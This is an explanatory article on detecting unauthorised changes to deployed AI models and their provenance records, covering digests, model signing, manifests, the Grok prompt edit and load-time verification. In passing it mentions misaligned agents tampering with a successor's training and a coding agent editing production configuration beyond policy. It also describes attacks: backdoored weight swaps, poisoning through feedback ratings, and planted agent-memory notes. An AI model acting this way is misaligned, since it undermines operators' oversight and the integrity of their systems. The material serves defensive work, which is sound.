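# Detecting unauthorised changes to deployed AI models and their provenance records

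## What can change in a deployed model and which changes are unauthorised

Organisations normally test and approve an AI model before putting it into service. Afterwards, people and programs can still write to the storage that holds the model's files, its settings stay editable, and many models keep learning from new data. Detecting unauthorised changes means finding out, between assessments, whether the model in service is still the approved one or a legitimate successor, and whether its provenance records still match it. Most of the tools come from software security and fit AI models imperfectly, partly because a learning model may change every night, while a released program stays the same until somebody releases a new version.

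Suppose an operator deploys a language model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, which are also called weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the weights take up 14 GB. The operator fine-tunes the model every day, training it a little further on recent data, and formally validates it every 90 days, a period called the validation cycle. Up to 90 states of the model, including the approved one, answer requests in each cycle on the basis of a single assessment, and as many as 89 of them did not exist at the time of that assessment. If somebody tampers with the model on a random day, the next validation is about 45 days away on average.

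That validation may also miss the tampering. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular phrase or context. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge in *AI Integrity*, a report on secret modifications of AI systems, that testing only a model's answers is unlikely to uncover one.

Any model artifact can change, meaning any file or setting that determines what a deployed model does. Besides the weights, this covers the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes), the configuration, any adapter (a small add-on set of weights) and the system prompt (the standing instructions that the operator places before every user's request). *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) separates artifacts that people can read from artifacts that training produced. An engineer can see what changed between two versions of a system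 prompt by reading them, but not between two sets of 7 billion numbers, which is why much of this work relies on cryptography.

### Digests, signatures, attestations and provenance records

A cryptographic hash function H takes a file of any length and computes a short, fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte digest for both a one-line system prompt and a 14 GB weight file. If one bit of the weights changes, about half the bits of the digest change, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. So if H(x) = H(y), then x and y are, for practical purposes, the same file.

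Comparing digests shows only whether a model's files match the reference version. A single flipped bit on a failing disk and a complete replacement of the model both produce a mismatch, and the comparison doesn't show how much changed, who changed it or why. The reference digest must also be trustworthy, because an intruder who can overwrite both the weights and the stored digest can make the altered model pass the check.

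Digital signatures protect the reference value. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature over the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Google (2023) describes how signatures let users of ordinary software check that nobody has tampered with a program or replaced it. A valid signature proves that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not prove that this person was authorised to use the key, that the model is any good, or that the file is current. If an intruder restores the day 12 weights on day 60, the old signature still verifies.

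An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, a process or a machine that another party can verify, for instance that a certain training job read a certain dataset and wrote a file with a certain digest. In a hardware attestation, the signing key is stored in a chip, and the statement covers which software and data a machine loaded. Verification shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Whether the statement is true depends on what the signer could know, and a training server controlled by an intruder can produce false statements with valid signatures.

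The provenance record gives an artifact's maker, the data and earlier model it came from, and the process used to make it. Foley & Lardner's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026), a law firm's guide to contracts with AI suppliers, compares it to a chain of custody and counts as part of it who modified the model, what testing took place and how the parties tracked changes. A signature ties the record to a signer but does not make its contents true, and the contents are unusually hard to confirm for AI models. An operator can sometimes check an ordinary program's origin by rebuilding it from source and comparing digests. Training rarely repeats bit for bit, so, as Cesarano and Monperrus argue, a matching digest does not show whether the recorded procedure produced the operator's checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights).

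Signatures on model files are also more developed than provenance records that resist tampering. When Google (2025) presented a software package for signing models, it called signatures the foundation and listed fully tamper-proof metadata records as a future goal.

### Provenance drift

The phrase "provenance drift" is new and appears in *AI Supply Chain Security* (Campbell, 2026), a preprint that proposes a framework for recording and signing the origins of AI models. The framework scores maturity on five levels, and detecting provenance drift belongs to the top level. The indicator is whether an organisation has tooling "to detect unauthorized changes to model artifacts or provenance records between validation cycles". The preprint is labelled "not peer-reviewed". Three weeks later, the journal *Systems* published a revised version as a "Hypothesis" article, which keeps the same indicator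 and states that the framework has had no large-scale operational test. Campbell built the framework from 54 policy documents, standards, papers and incident reports, so the indicator describes a capability organisations should have and gives no evidence of how well existing tools perform.

The underlying idea appeared earlier in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021), which proposed protecting training data with cryptographic authentication and provenance, as an alternative to algorithms that look for suspicious examples.

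As a working definition, provenance drift is a growing mismatch between the artifacts in use and their provenance records, whichever of the two changed. It can happen without an attacker. On day 3, an engineer edits the example model's configuration and forgets to update the record. On day 20, the nightly job starts using a new data source, which nobody records. By day 60, the record no longer matches the deployed model, even though someone approved each change.

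This definition and Campbell's indicator cover some of the same cases, but not all. A forgotten record entry is drift but may involve no unauthorised change to the model, while an intruder who alters both the model and its record makes an unauthorised change that leaves no mismatch. A tool that only compares the current record with the current files will miss that change. It has to compare both with an older, signed baseline that the intruder could not alter. This baseline lists the artifacts in the last approved state, with the digest of each.

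Data drift and concept drift are changes in the world outside the model. Data drift is a change in the inputs the model receives, written P(x), as when users start to ask about a product that did not exist when training ended. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, written P(y|x), as when a tax rate rises and a previously correct answer becomes wrong. Both can occur while every file and record stays exactly as the assessors left it. Monitoring products that advertise "drift detection" usually look for these two changes and may never compute a digest.

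### Four cases

Artifacts and records can each change or stay the same, which gives four combinations. Each has innocent instances and hostile ones.

| What changed | An authorised instance | An unauthorised instance |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact only | With approval, an engineer repairs the tokenizer file during an outage and updates the record next morning | An intruder replaces the weights with a poisoned copy |
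| Record only | The data team corrects a wrong dataset version | An employee deletes the entry for a dataset that the company had no licence to use |
| Artifact and record | The nightly update writes new weights and a new signed record | An intruder with the signing key installs other weights and signs a matching record |
| Neither, but behaviour differs | The operator moves to a faster serving library, and some answers shift slightly | Somebody reroutes requests to another model while the approved files lie untouched on disk |

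The standard example of a changed artifact under an unchanged record is the weight swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about cruder damage, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, because developers log the model's error at each checkpoint and would notice a sudden jump. A poisoned model may still perform well on ordinary requests. If the deployed model is not supposed to change, comparing digests catches the swap at once. For the example model, the comparison with day 0 fails on day 1 and every day after, because each legitimate update also changes the digest. A useful check must therefore establish whether today's digest belongs to an approved update.

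When only the record changes, testing the model cannot detect the change, because the model is the same. The harm comes later, when somebody relies on the record. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion and many derived generators that nobody could fully list. After such a discovery, operators search their records for affected models, and the search misses any model whose record no longer lists the dataset.

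A hostile change to both the artifact and its record is the hardest to detect, because it looks the same from the outside as a routine update. Campbell counts unauthorised updates in continuous deployment pipelines, the automated systems that build and release software, among the main threats after deployment. Something similar happened early in 2026 to LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to language models. Attackers used a compromised dependency in its release pipeline to publish a backdoored version. Users who checked only that the release came from the usual place would have found nothing wrong.

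A model's behaviour can change while its files and records stay the same. Customers who use a model through a provider's online interface encounter this most often because they have no files to compare. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public changelog and no way for customers to return to the earlier version. OpenAI was presumably entitled to change its own model, but a hospital may have validated an application on the earlier behaviour and never approved the change. The same change can therefore be authorised under the provider's policy and unauthorised under the customer's.

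Which case a change falls into also depends on what the operator includes in the manifest, the list of a model's artifacts and their digests. Many systems look up documents when a request arrives, and operators can update that document store without changing the model. If the manifest includes the store, a planted document shows up as a changed artifact. If it doesn't, staff see only odd answers and unchanged digests. The same applies to a system prompt stored in a database field that nobody thought of as part of the model.

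### Why no digest can show authorisation

The two changes in each pair in the table can look the same at the level of bits. The engineer's tokenizer repair and the intruder's swap both change the digest but leave the old record in place, and no further computation on the files will tell them apart. They differ in whether a person with the right to approve the change did so under a policy in force at the time.

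A checking system therefore needs evidence from outside the artifact. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each deployment, that somebody independently verify that the deployed model matches an authorised checkpoint, and that logs record who approved it, what testing took place and what behaviour the approvers intended. Cryptography supports this process by binding each approval to one digest, so that nobody can move the approval to another file. A signature alone does not show that the signer had the authority to sign. For example, a junior engineer's key can produce a valid signature on a model that only the safety board may approve under company rules.

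Daily updates complicate this because nobody meets to approve each of the 89 updates in a cycle. In practice, the operator approves a process in advance, and an update counts as authorised if it comes from a specified training job, uses data from specified sources and stays within set limits. Campbell, who proposes three signing modes to limit the overhead, wants every update treated as a new supply-chain event with its own record, signature and attestation check. This makes each update traceable to the approved process, but it doesn't address cases where the process runs as approved and an outsider controls what goes into it. Banerjee and Aarne describe how users could prompt a model to give biased answers and then give those answers "thumbs up" ratings, which the operator feeds into later training. Every resulting file has a valid signature and an accurate record. Whether the change is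 unauthorised depends partly on the definition, because the operator authorised the update but would have refused its content. Checks on files and records will not settle this, and only examining the data or the model's behaviour might.

### Who might make the change

Outside attackers must first gain access. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation states the most likely to attack the integrity of an AI system. States have money and knowledge of undisclosed software flaws, and they can break into networks, deceive or recruit employees, or compromise a supplier. Once inside, they can access whatever the compromised account can, which may include the signing key. Banerjee and Aarne think terrorist groups are mostly limited to poisoning public datasets, which would affect the example model only if its nightly update uses public data. They leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main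 actors because they judge that corrupting a model earns little compared with ransomware or theft. This seems to underestimate the risk from criminals. The backdoored LiteLLM release stole cloud credentials, server login keys and the secrets of cluster-management software. Anyone who obtains these can often overwrite a model too, even if they were stolen for another purpose.

Insiders can change a model without breaking in. Engineers who work on training handle the pipelines, data and weights directly. Executives have less direct access but more power over the controls. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security rules, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review afterwards. Detection of insider changes fails wherever one person can both make a change and approve it.

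Suppliers can change only what they deliver, but their changes arrive through the normal delivery route. A data vendor may alter its cleaning procedure, or a web-crawling service its rule for removing duplicates. Cesarano and Monperrus note that such a change enters the customer's dataset unnoticed unless the customer recorded the state of the source when acquiring the data. The example model's record would still correctly list the same vendor and dataset name.

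The automated pipeline often has the widest write access. In the example, it writes the weights, the record and the signature every night. A small edit to its settings, such as a rule for routing data or retrying failed downloads, can change the make-up of the training data even though the data sources and training code stay the same. Anyone who gains control of the pipeline also gains its permissions, so their changes will carry genuine signatures.

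AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, increasingly work inside these same pipelines. Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned agents, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, among their main threat actors. They assume these agents have direct access to training infrastructure and data, and are particularly concerned that an agent could tamper with the training of its successor. An agent can also make unauthorised changes without being misaligned. For example, a coding agent told to fix a failed deployment may edit the production model's configuration because that makes the error go away. If the policy did not allow the agent to make that change, it is unauthorised even though the agent's permissions allowed it. If the agent works under an engineer's account, the log will also wrongly record the engineer as the author.

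## Recording and signing the approved state

The operator needs a signed baseline to recognise a change, whoever makes it. For the example model, the baseline dates from day 0 and covers everything the assessors examined. The operator stores it where neither the model's servers nor the nightly job can overwrite it.

The main open format for such a record is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation announced in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a single signature file that covers a collection of related files of any type or size.

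### Building the manifest

Suppose the 14 GB of weights are in three files, stored with a tokenizer file and a configuration file. The signing program computes a digest of each file, usually with SHA-256. It can split very large files and hash the pieces in parallel. It then writes each file's path and digest into the manifest.

The program puts the manifest into a canonical form, with a fixed order and spelling, so that the same files always produce the same bytes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests computing a root digest at this point. One way is R = H(d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ … ‖ dₙ), where H is the hash function, dᵢ is the digest of file i and ‖ means joining end to end. R is a 32-byte identifier for the whole model that other documents can refer to.

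Next, the program places the manifest in an in-toto statement, an open format for claims about software. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* requires a subject (the artifacts and their digests) and a predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim that follows. The program signs the statement and puts it in an envelope with the signature. It then wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or certificate chain. Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software, and its developers also maintain the reference program for OMS.

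The output is one small file beside the model, called model.sig by default. Engineers call this a detached signature because it leaves the model files unchanged. The signature covers only the short statement, but the digests in that statement extend its protection to all 14 GB.

Signing each file separately would be simpler but weaker. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains, users could then mix files not meant to work together. An intruder could combine the weights from day 40 with the tokenizer from day 0, and both signatures would verify. Signing the model as one block prevents this, but a verifier that needs one component must read the whole model. Signing a manifest lets the verifier check only the files it will load and still confirm that they belong together.

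### Verifying the signature

Verification repeats the signing steps and compares the results:

1. The verifier decides whose signature to accept, by naming a public key, a certificate authority or a login identity.
2. The program reads the signature file and checks that the key or certificate belongs to that signer.
3. It checks the signature over the statement. If this fails, it stops, because the digests inside can no longer serve as a reference.
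4. It extracts the signed digests and recomputes the digest of every file on disk.
5. It compares the two lists and accepts the model only if they match in full, with no file changed, missing or added.

Red Hat tested signature verification on Granite 3.2, a 2-billion-parameter model from IBM. Verification succeeded on the original model. After the testers deleted the configuration file, verification failed with a signature mismatch, even though all the weights were still present.

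In practice, the most important step is deciding whose signature to accept. Anybody with an email account can produce a valid signature, so a verifier who checks only that a signature is valid will accept an intruder's. According to the documentation of Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the reference program, verification has no sensible default setting and the user must configure it.

Exclusions are another weak point, because the signature does not protect excluded files. The program skips Git version-control files by default, and users can exclude more. Bean (2025) proposed in *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* that it also skip signature and attestation files, so that later statements about a model would not break its original signature. In April 2026, the maintainers put the change on hold until they had a general rule for exclusions. Their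 caution seems right. The operator should keep the exclusion list short, fix it in the verification policy and make sure the serving program never loads anything from an excluded path.

### What an attacker must steal

OMS works with several kinds of key. They all produce equally valid signatures, but the kind of key determines what an attacker would have to steal to forge one.

| Signing method | What the attacker needs | What limits the damage |
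|---|---|---|
| Own key pair, stored in a file | A copy of the private key | Nothing, until the operator tells every verifier to reject the key |
| Key pair in a hardware device | Access to a machine that can use the device, and its PIN | The attacker can normally sign only while that access lasts |
| Company certificate | The certificate's private key, or control of the authority that issues certificates | Expiry and revocation, if verifiers check them |
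| Short-lived key tied to a login identity | The signer's account, or control of the automated workflow that signs | The certificate soon expires, and a log shows each signature |

A signing key stored in a file is easy to set up, but a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Hardware devices address this problem. Sigstore's program supports them, but it can also read the device's PIN from a file. If that file is on the signing server, an intruder there can request signatures without extracting the key. Keys can also be extracted from some hardware. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes, about chips that protect models in use, that a valid signature is no evidence of whether the key was authorised or extracted by an attacker.

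Company certificates add a central authority that can vouch for many signers and later revoke their certificates. An attacker who controls this authority can issue a certificate in anyone's name without stealing that person's key.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how to sign models with short-lived keys, so that the signer has no long-term key to protect. The signer or the training job proves its identity through a login service such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that is valid for about as long as it takes to sign one model. The signature and certificate are then added to a transparency log, an append-only list that the signer can check for signatures it didn't make.

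This moves the risk from keys to accounts and workflows. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a compromised workflow can publish a malicious release when the workflow's identity is the publishing credential. If the example model's nightly job runs on GitHub, its signing identity consists of a repository, a workflow file and a branch. Anyone who can change that file on that branch can sign as the job.

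The nightly job should therefore never sign the baseline. Two members of the assessment team could each sign it, using accounts the pipeline cannot access, and the verifier could require both signatures. Short-lived keys suit this arrangement because few assessors want to protect a private key for years. An operator who doesn't want names and signing times in a public log can run a private Sigstore installation, though its administrators then become targets for attackers.

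### Which publishers sign their models

Of the publishers that have described their own model signing, NVIDIA has done the most. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025), NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025, and it describes itself as the first major model hub to do so.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that engineers integrated OMS into Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, but it also calls the work an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, the platform automatically signs a model during upload, under the uploader's identity. This is convenient, but the signature also covers any changes made to the model before the upload.

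IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore with an IBM identity and publishes instructions for verifying them. In April 2026, IBM's *Signature verification* page still called the feature experimental and warned of breaking changes. The October 2025 release of the reference program was an alpha version.

Elsewhere, signatures remain uncommon. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that many repositories give limited cryptographic assurance about a model's origin or modification history, and that companies rarely record how they alter models after downloading them. The second gap matters to the example operator because a supplier's signature covers only the model as released and stops matching after the first night of fine-tuning. The operator therefore has to sign its own baseline, even if the supplier signs everything.

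### Grok's system prompt

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated its internal policies.

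Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever edited Grok's prompt in May bypassed xAI's review process. It also notes that in February Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which an xAI co-founder blamed on an employee who had pushed an unapproved prompt change. The public evidence that the May edit was unauthorised comes from xAI, and VentureBeat found the company's statement imprecise about who was responsible and about the technical details.

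If xAI's account is correct, the edit did not change Grok's weights, so a manifest that listed only the weights would not have detected it. If the manifest had also included the system prompt, and the server had checked each new prompt against it before use, the check would have failed at 3:15 a.m., before users saw any answers based on the edited prompt. This assumes that the person who edited the prompt could not also sign a new manifest, which is doubtful if one employee could bypass the review process.

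xAI's response included a round-the-clock monitoring team and, as IT-Online reports, the publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Publication lets outsiders read the text that xAI says it uses. They still have to trust that the running bot uses the same text.

Signing would not have prevented every problem with Grok's prompts. In July 2025, NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI had removed another directive after the bot produced toxic content. If someone with authority had approved that directive, its digest would have matched the baseline.

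### What the baseline must cover

CoSAI mentions weights, configuration files, tokenizers and training logs as typical parts of a signed model. That describes a model as a supplier ships it, but a deployed system has more artifacts. The baseline should include all ten of the following.

| Component | What a change could do | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Alter any behaviour | Digest of each file |
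| Tokenizer | Make the model read one word as another | Digest of each file |
| Configuration | Change how the program builds the model or picks its words | Digest of the file, including generation settings |
| Chat template, the pattern that arranges prompts and messages into one input | Add a hidden instruction to every request | Digest, even if the template sits inside another file |
| Computational graph, the sequence of operations that some formats store with the weights | Add a branch that replaces the answer to chosen inputs | Digest of the graph file |
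| Adapters | Give an untouched base model new behaviour | Digest of each adapter and of its base model |
| Memory tables, learned lookup tables that some designs keep apart from the main weights | Change what the model retrieves for certain phrases | Digest of each table |
| System prompt | Redirect the model, as happened to Grok | Digest of the exact text |
| Retrieval index, the searchable document store that the model consults | Supply false facts or planted instructions | Digest of a dated snapshot and of the program that searches it |
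| Safety filters, separate programs or models that block certain requests and answers | Let through what the assessors saw blocked | Digests of their files, rules and thresholds |

OMS can sign any file, so it can cover all of these, though several must first be exported to files. If the system prompt is in a database field, for example, the operator must export it in a fixed form before hashing, because an extra space or a different line ending changes the digest. The check then depends on the export program reading the same copy of the prompt as the server. If it reads a different copy, a matching digest doesn't show that the server is using the approved prompt.

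Two manifests work better here than one. The first covers the model as the supplier or training job produced it, including the weights, tokenizer and graph. The second covers the deployment and lists the first manifest's root digest alongside the system prompt, filters and adapters. Staff can then correct the prompt and sign a short new deployment manifest without reprocessing the 14 GB of weights, and the signature still ties the prompt to a specific model.

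The operator should also record which components are absent. If the approved system had no adapter, the operator should state in the deployment manifest that the adapter list is empty. Otherwise, a checker that compares only the listed components will accept an adapter added later.

### Parts meant to change

Some components are supposed to change between validations. An AI agent, for example, may have a memory where it writes notes during one task and reads them in the next. A fixed digest of this memory would stop matching within minutes of deployment, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. Leaving the memory out of the checks is no better, because a planted note such as "send invoices to this new address" can change what the agent does for months.

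The operator can instead sign the rules for changing the store. The baseline records the store's content on day 0, the digest of the program that writes to it, who or what may trigger a write, and any limits on the size or type of content. A log records the content and author of each later write, along with the digest of the previous log entry. Replaying the log from day 0 should reproduce the current store exactly. If somebody edits the store directly, the replayed store will have a different digest from the current one.

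How to treat an index depends on how often it changes. If the operator refreshes it once a week, somebody can approve and sign each snapshot, as with a new system prompt. If documents arrive continuously, the index needs the same treatment as agent memory.

Neither method checks the content itself. If a user persuades an agent to remember a false fact, the replay will still succeed because the user took the permitted route. The log shows when the note was added and in which conversation, so staff can remove it and anything else from the same source. The example model's weights also change every night, but those changes are large and the approved process is more complicated, so the weights need their own signing methods.

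### How long a signature lasts

A Sigstore certificate expires soon after it is issued, but the baseline has to last at least 90 days. The signature remains usable because the log entry proves that the signer made it while the certificate was valid. With an ordinary company certificate, the operator needs a trusted timestamp to prove this.

Because old signatures still pass verification, the operator should also include a cycle number and an end date in the signed content and configure verifiers to reject an expired baseline. For the example model, the day 0 baseline would expire on day 90 unless the assessors renewed it.

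In the longer term, quantum computers could break the signatures themselves. Most signing systems today use RSA or elliptic-curve methods such as ECDSA, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key for both. Post-quantum signatures rely on mathematical problems that researchers believe such a machine could not solve. The US standards agency NIST has standardised two of them, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA.

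Campbell's *AI Supply Chain Security* recommends a hybrid bundle with one signature of each generation. Its size breaks down as follows:

| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| ML-DSA-65 signature | 3,309 bytes |
| ECDSA signature | about 71 bytes |
| Certificate chain | about 6.4 KB |
| Formatting | about 2 KB |
| Total | about 11.8 KB |

The total is the same for any size of model, because the signatures cover a short record and not the weights directly. For the example model, it is less than a millionth of 14 GB, and storing a bundle for all 90 states of a cycle would take about 1.1 MB. Checking the ML-DSA signature takes about 54 microseconds by Campbell's calculation, while hashing the weights takes seconds. These figures are based on published component sizes and speeds, and nobody has measured them in a working system, but the bundles are so small that size is unlikely to be an obstacle.

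The hybrid bundle protects against quantum forgery only if verifiers require both signatures. For compatibility, Campbell also allows older verifiers to check only the ECDSA signature. Those verifiers will accept forged signatures once someone can forge ECDSA.

Campbell argues for moving early because attackers could collect signed models now and forge signatures later. He calls this "harvest-now, forge-later", after the established worry that spies record encrypted messages today to decrypt them in future. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because an operator can re-sign an old record with a new method before the old one fails, whereas a recorded message stays exposed whatever its owner does. Collecting signatures early also helps the forger little, since the public key is enough to attack. A baseline that lapses after 90 days faces hardly any of this risk, but records that courts or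 regulators may consult in 20 years face more. For those records, Campbell recommends SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions and whose signatures take 16,224 bytes at the suggested setting.

Hardware may delay the move to post-quantum signatures more than their size does. Campbell notes that the security chips now in service cannot produce these signatures natively, and version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's program accepts only elliptic-curve keys on hardware devices. For now, an operator may have to choose between a post-quantum signature and a key held in hardware.

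He also advises operators to keep old signing keys so that they can verify old records, but verification needs only the public keys and certificates. Destroying private keys that are no longer used leaves fewer keys for an attacker to steal.

### Binding more facts to the model

A baseline of digests identifies the approved model but does not record why it was approved. CoSAI proposes signing further claims about a model, of three kinds. An integrity claim ties the model to a digest. A provenance claim states that a given process produced the model from given inputs. A property claim states anything else, such as that the model reached a particular score on a test. Each claim ends with the identity of whoever makes it, and each recipient decides whom to trust on which matters.

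For the example model, the training team could sign the provenance claim, an outside laboratory could sign the test results, and the safety board could sign the approval with its end date. All three signed statements would refer to the same root digest. The deployment system would then apply a written policy, such as refusing any model without a passing result from the laboratory. CoSAI's policies can also include rules that no signature covers, such as a ban on pickle files, which can run code when a program loads them.

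CoSAI describes three stages of adoption: signing the model as a single opaque object, linking its signature to those of the models it derives from, and signing structured claims that software can check against policy. Published tools mostly support the first stage. The OMS format has a place for additional fields, and Maruseac and colleagues suggest using them for training data sources, model version, hardware and compliance attributes, but describe support for this as future work. In the meantime, an operator can sign such claims as separate in-toto statements. Sharif has submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force that proposes dedicated records for training data and for quantised models (copies with less precise numbers), but such drafts have no official standing as standards.

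CoSAI argues that signed claims force attackers to compromise several parties, such as the system that produces the model and the one that issues certificates. This holds only if different people run them. If one nightly job trains and tests the model and signs all the claims, an intruder needs to compromise only that job.

### Signing a model that is already compromised

If an intruder plants a backdoor before validation and the tests miss it, the assessors will sign the backdoored weights. Later comparisons with that baseline will not detect the backdoor, because the deployed weights will match the signed ones. Restoring the approved version after another incident would also restore the backdoor.

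Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, writes that a stored hash shows that the bytes haven't changed since somebody recorded it, but not whether they were ever the right ones. Signing tools, which he presents as the answer to this second question, answer only part of it. They show whether the bytes came from the expected signer, but not whether the signer's own copy was clean. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building its software, and its normal process then signed the result. CoSAI mentions the attack as an example of leaked signing keys, but it is better known as a case of a company signing its own compromised software.

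CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. The operator of the example model could take three digests: one when the training job writes the weights, one of the copy that the assessors load for testing, and one of the copy that goes into service. If all three match, nobody swapped the model between these steps. The approvers should sign the digest that the assessors computed themselves, since a digest supplied by the training team may belong to a different copy.

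Recording and signing the approved state doesn't help if the model was compromised earlier, through poisoned training data or an altered training program. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But it goes too far in saying that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because a valid signature on a faulty model is good evidence that the producer released exactly that model.

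## Checking model files against the signed record

A signed baseline is useful for detecting changes only if someone compares the files with it. The operator of the example model can do this before a server loads the model, while it loads, and on a schedule afterwards. On most days the operator uses the manifest signed for the previous night's update rather than the one from day 0, but the comparison works the same way.

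### Before loading

The checking program should finish before any other program loads the files, because loading some formats, such as pickle, can run code. It follows the verification steps described earlier, but compares file sizes before computing any digests. This takes almost no time and catches broken downloads and careless replacements, but not careful ones, because two versions of the same model at the same precision normally have the same size.

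Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) supplied a verifier of this kind in *BADENGRAM* and tested it on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available model with 176 billion parameters. Publishers split models of this size into several files called shards. The signed manifest lists the digest of every shard, and the verifier rejects the model if a shard is missing, added or changed. It accepted the original checkpoint. After the researchers installed a backdoor that altered 32.8 million parameters, about 0.02% of the total, the verifier rejected the checkpoint and flagged exactly the six blocks of weights that had changed.

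Any other result would have meant a programming error, since flipping even a single bit changes the digest. The test is still useful because it ran the whole procedure on a full production checkpoint. It also shows why the manifest must be complete. The backdoor left every entry in the model's memory tables unchanged, so a verifier that hashed only those tables would have accepted the altered model. If a publisher ships such tables separately, the manifest must also state which version of the main model they belong to.

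Fogel and colleagues say their verifier cannot detect files that were already malicious when the publisher signed them, a compromised signing or build system, or changes in memory after verification. An expired version can also pass if the verifier does not check its expiry date.

### Between the check and the load

An intruder can change a model file after it is checked but before it is loaded, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Suppose the checking program starts reading the weights at 02:00:00, finishes at 02:00:28 and reports a match, and the serving program opens the same file at 02:00:30. Anyone who replaces the file in those two seconds puts unverified weights into service, and the log will show a successful check. An intruder can also alter the beginning of the file while the checking program is still hashing the end.

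The gap between checking a file and loading it is often much longer than two seconds. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) points out that slow verification leads operators to store and reuse the result, which goes stale if somebody changes the weights later. If the operator verifies the example model at 2 a.m. and adds a server at 3 p.m., the new server may load a file that nobody has checked for 13 hours.

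Sample code in the same paper shows how easily programmers create the gap. One function reads the model file and hashes it. The program then gives the file's path to the loader, which opens the file again. Unless the caller supplies the signers' keys, the printed function also marks the model as verified without comparing the hash with any reference value. The complete program may avoid both faults, but an engineer who copied this excerpt would reproduce them.

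The cleanest remedy is for the serving program to read the weights into memory once, hash those bytes and build the model from them. For the example model this needs 14 GB of spare memory, or less if the program processes the files one by one. Alternatively, the operator can copy the model to storage that the serving account cannot write to, verify the copy there and load only from it.

Read-only storage is the safer choice for loaders that use memory mapping, in which the operating system fetches each part of a file from disk only when the program first needs it. The program may therefore read some weights after the load appears complete, and a change made to the file before that can end up in the running model.

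### The software around the model

The same weights can behave differently under another version of the library that runs them, and no digest of the weights will show the difference. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a Python library that checks both the model file and its software environment. When an engineer saves a model, the library writes a manifest beside it with the file's SHA-256 digest and size, the Python version, the platform and the installed versions of up to nine machine-learning packages. Before opening the model, the library checks the manifest, size and digest, then compares the current environment with the recorded one.

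The library compares only the packages that its rules link to the model. For a model built with scikit-learn, a common package for classical machine learning, these are scikit-learn, NumPy, SciPy and joblib. Without this filter, every routine update on the server would raise a warning.

To test the filter, Dhekne saved models in one isolated environment and checked them in another, in 14 combinations. In ten, a relevant package had changed, and the library reported exactly that package, even for a change as small as scikit-learn 1.5.1 to 1.5.2. In the other four, no relevant package had changed and the library reported nothing, although one combination had new versions of six unrelated packages. All 14 results matched the predictions. Dhekne warns that the test shows that the program follows its own rules, but not how often it would catch problems in practice. The same project produced the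 library and the tests, and a reported version change doesn't prove that the model behaves differently.

Eight further tests covered tampering, and the library behaved as predicted in all of them. In four, the prediction was that it would accept the tampered material:

| What the tester did | Result |
|---|---|
| Changed the model but not the manifest | Rejected |
| Edited the digest in the manifest | Rejected |
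| Replaced a signed pair of model and manifest with an unsigned pair | Rejected |
| Signed a replacement with an untrusted key | Rejected |
| Replaced both the model and an unsigned manifest | Accepted |
| Edited the model's description in an unsigned manifest | Accepted |
| Signed a replacement with the trusted shared key | Accepted |
| Restored an older, validly signed pair | Accepted |

Modelstamp authenticates manifests with a secret key that the producer and verifier share. This is a weakness for the example operator because every server that can check a manifest can also forge one. With the public-key signatures described earlier, an intruder on a serving machine would find only a public key, which cannot create signatures.

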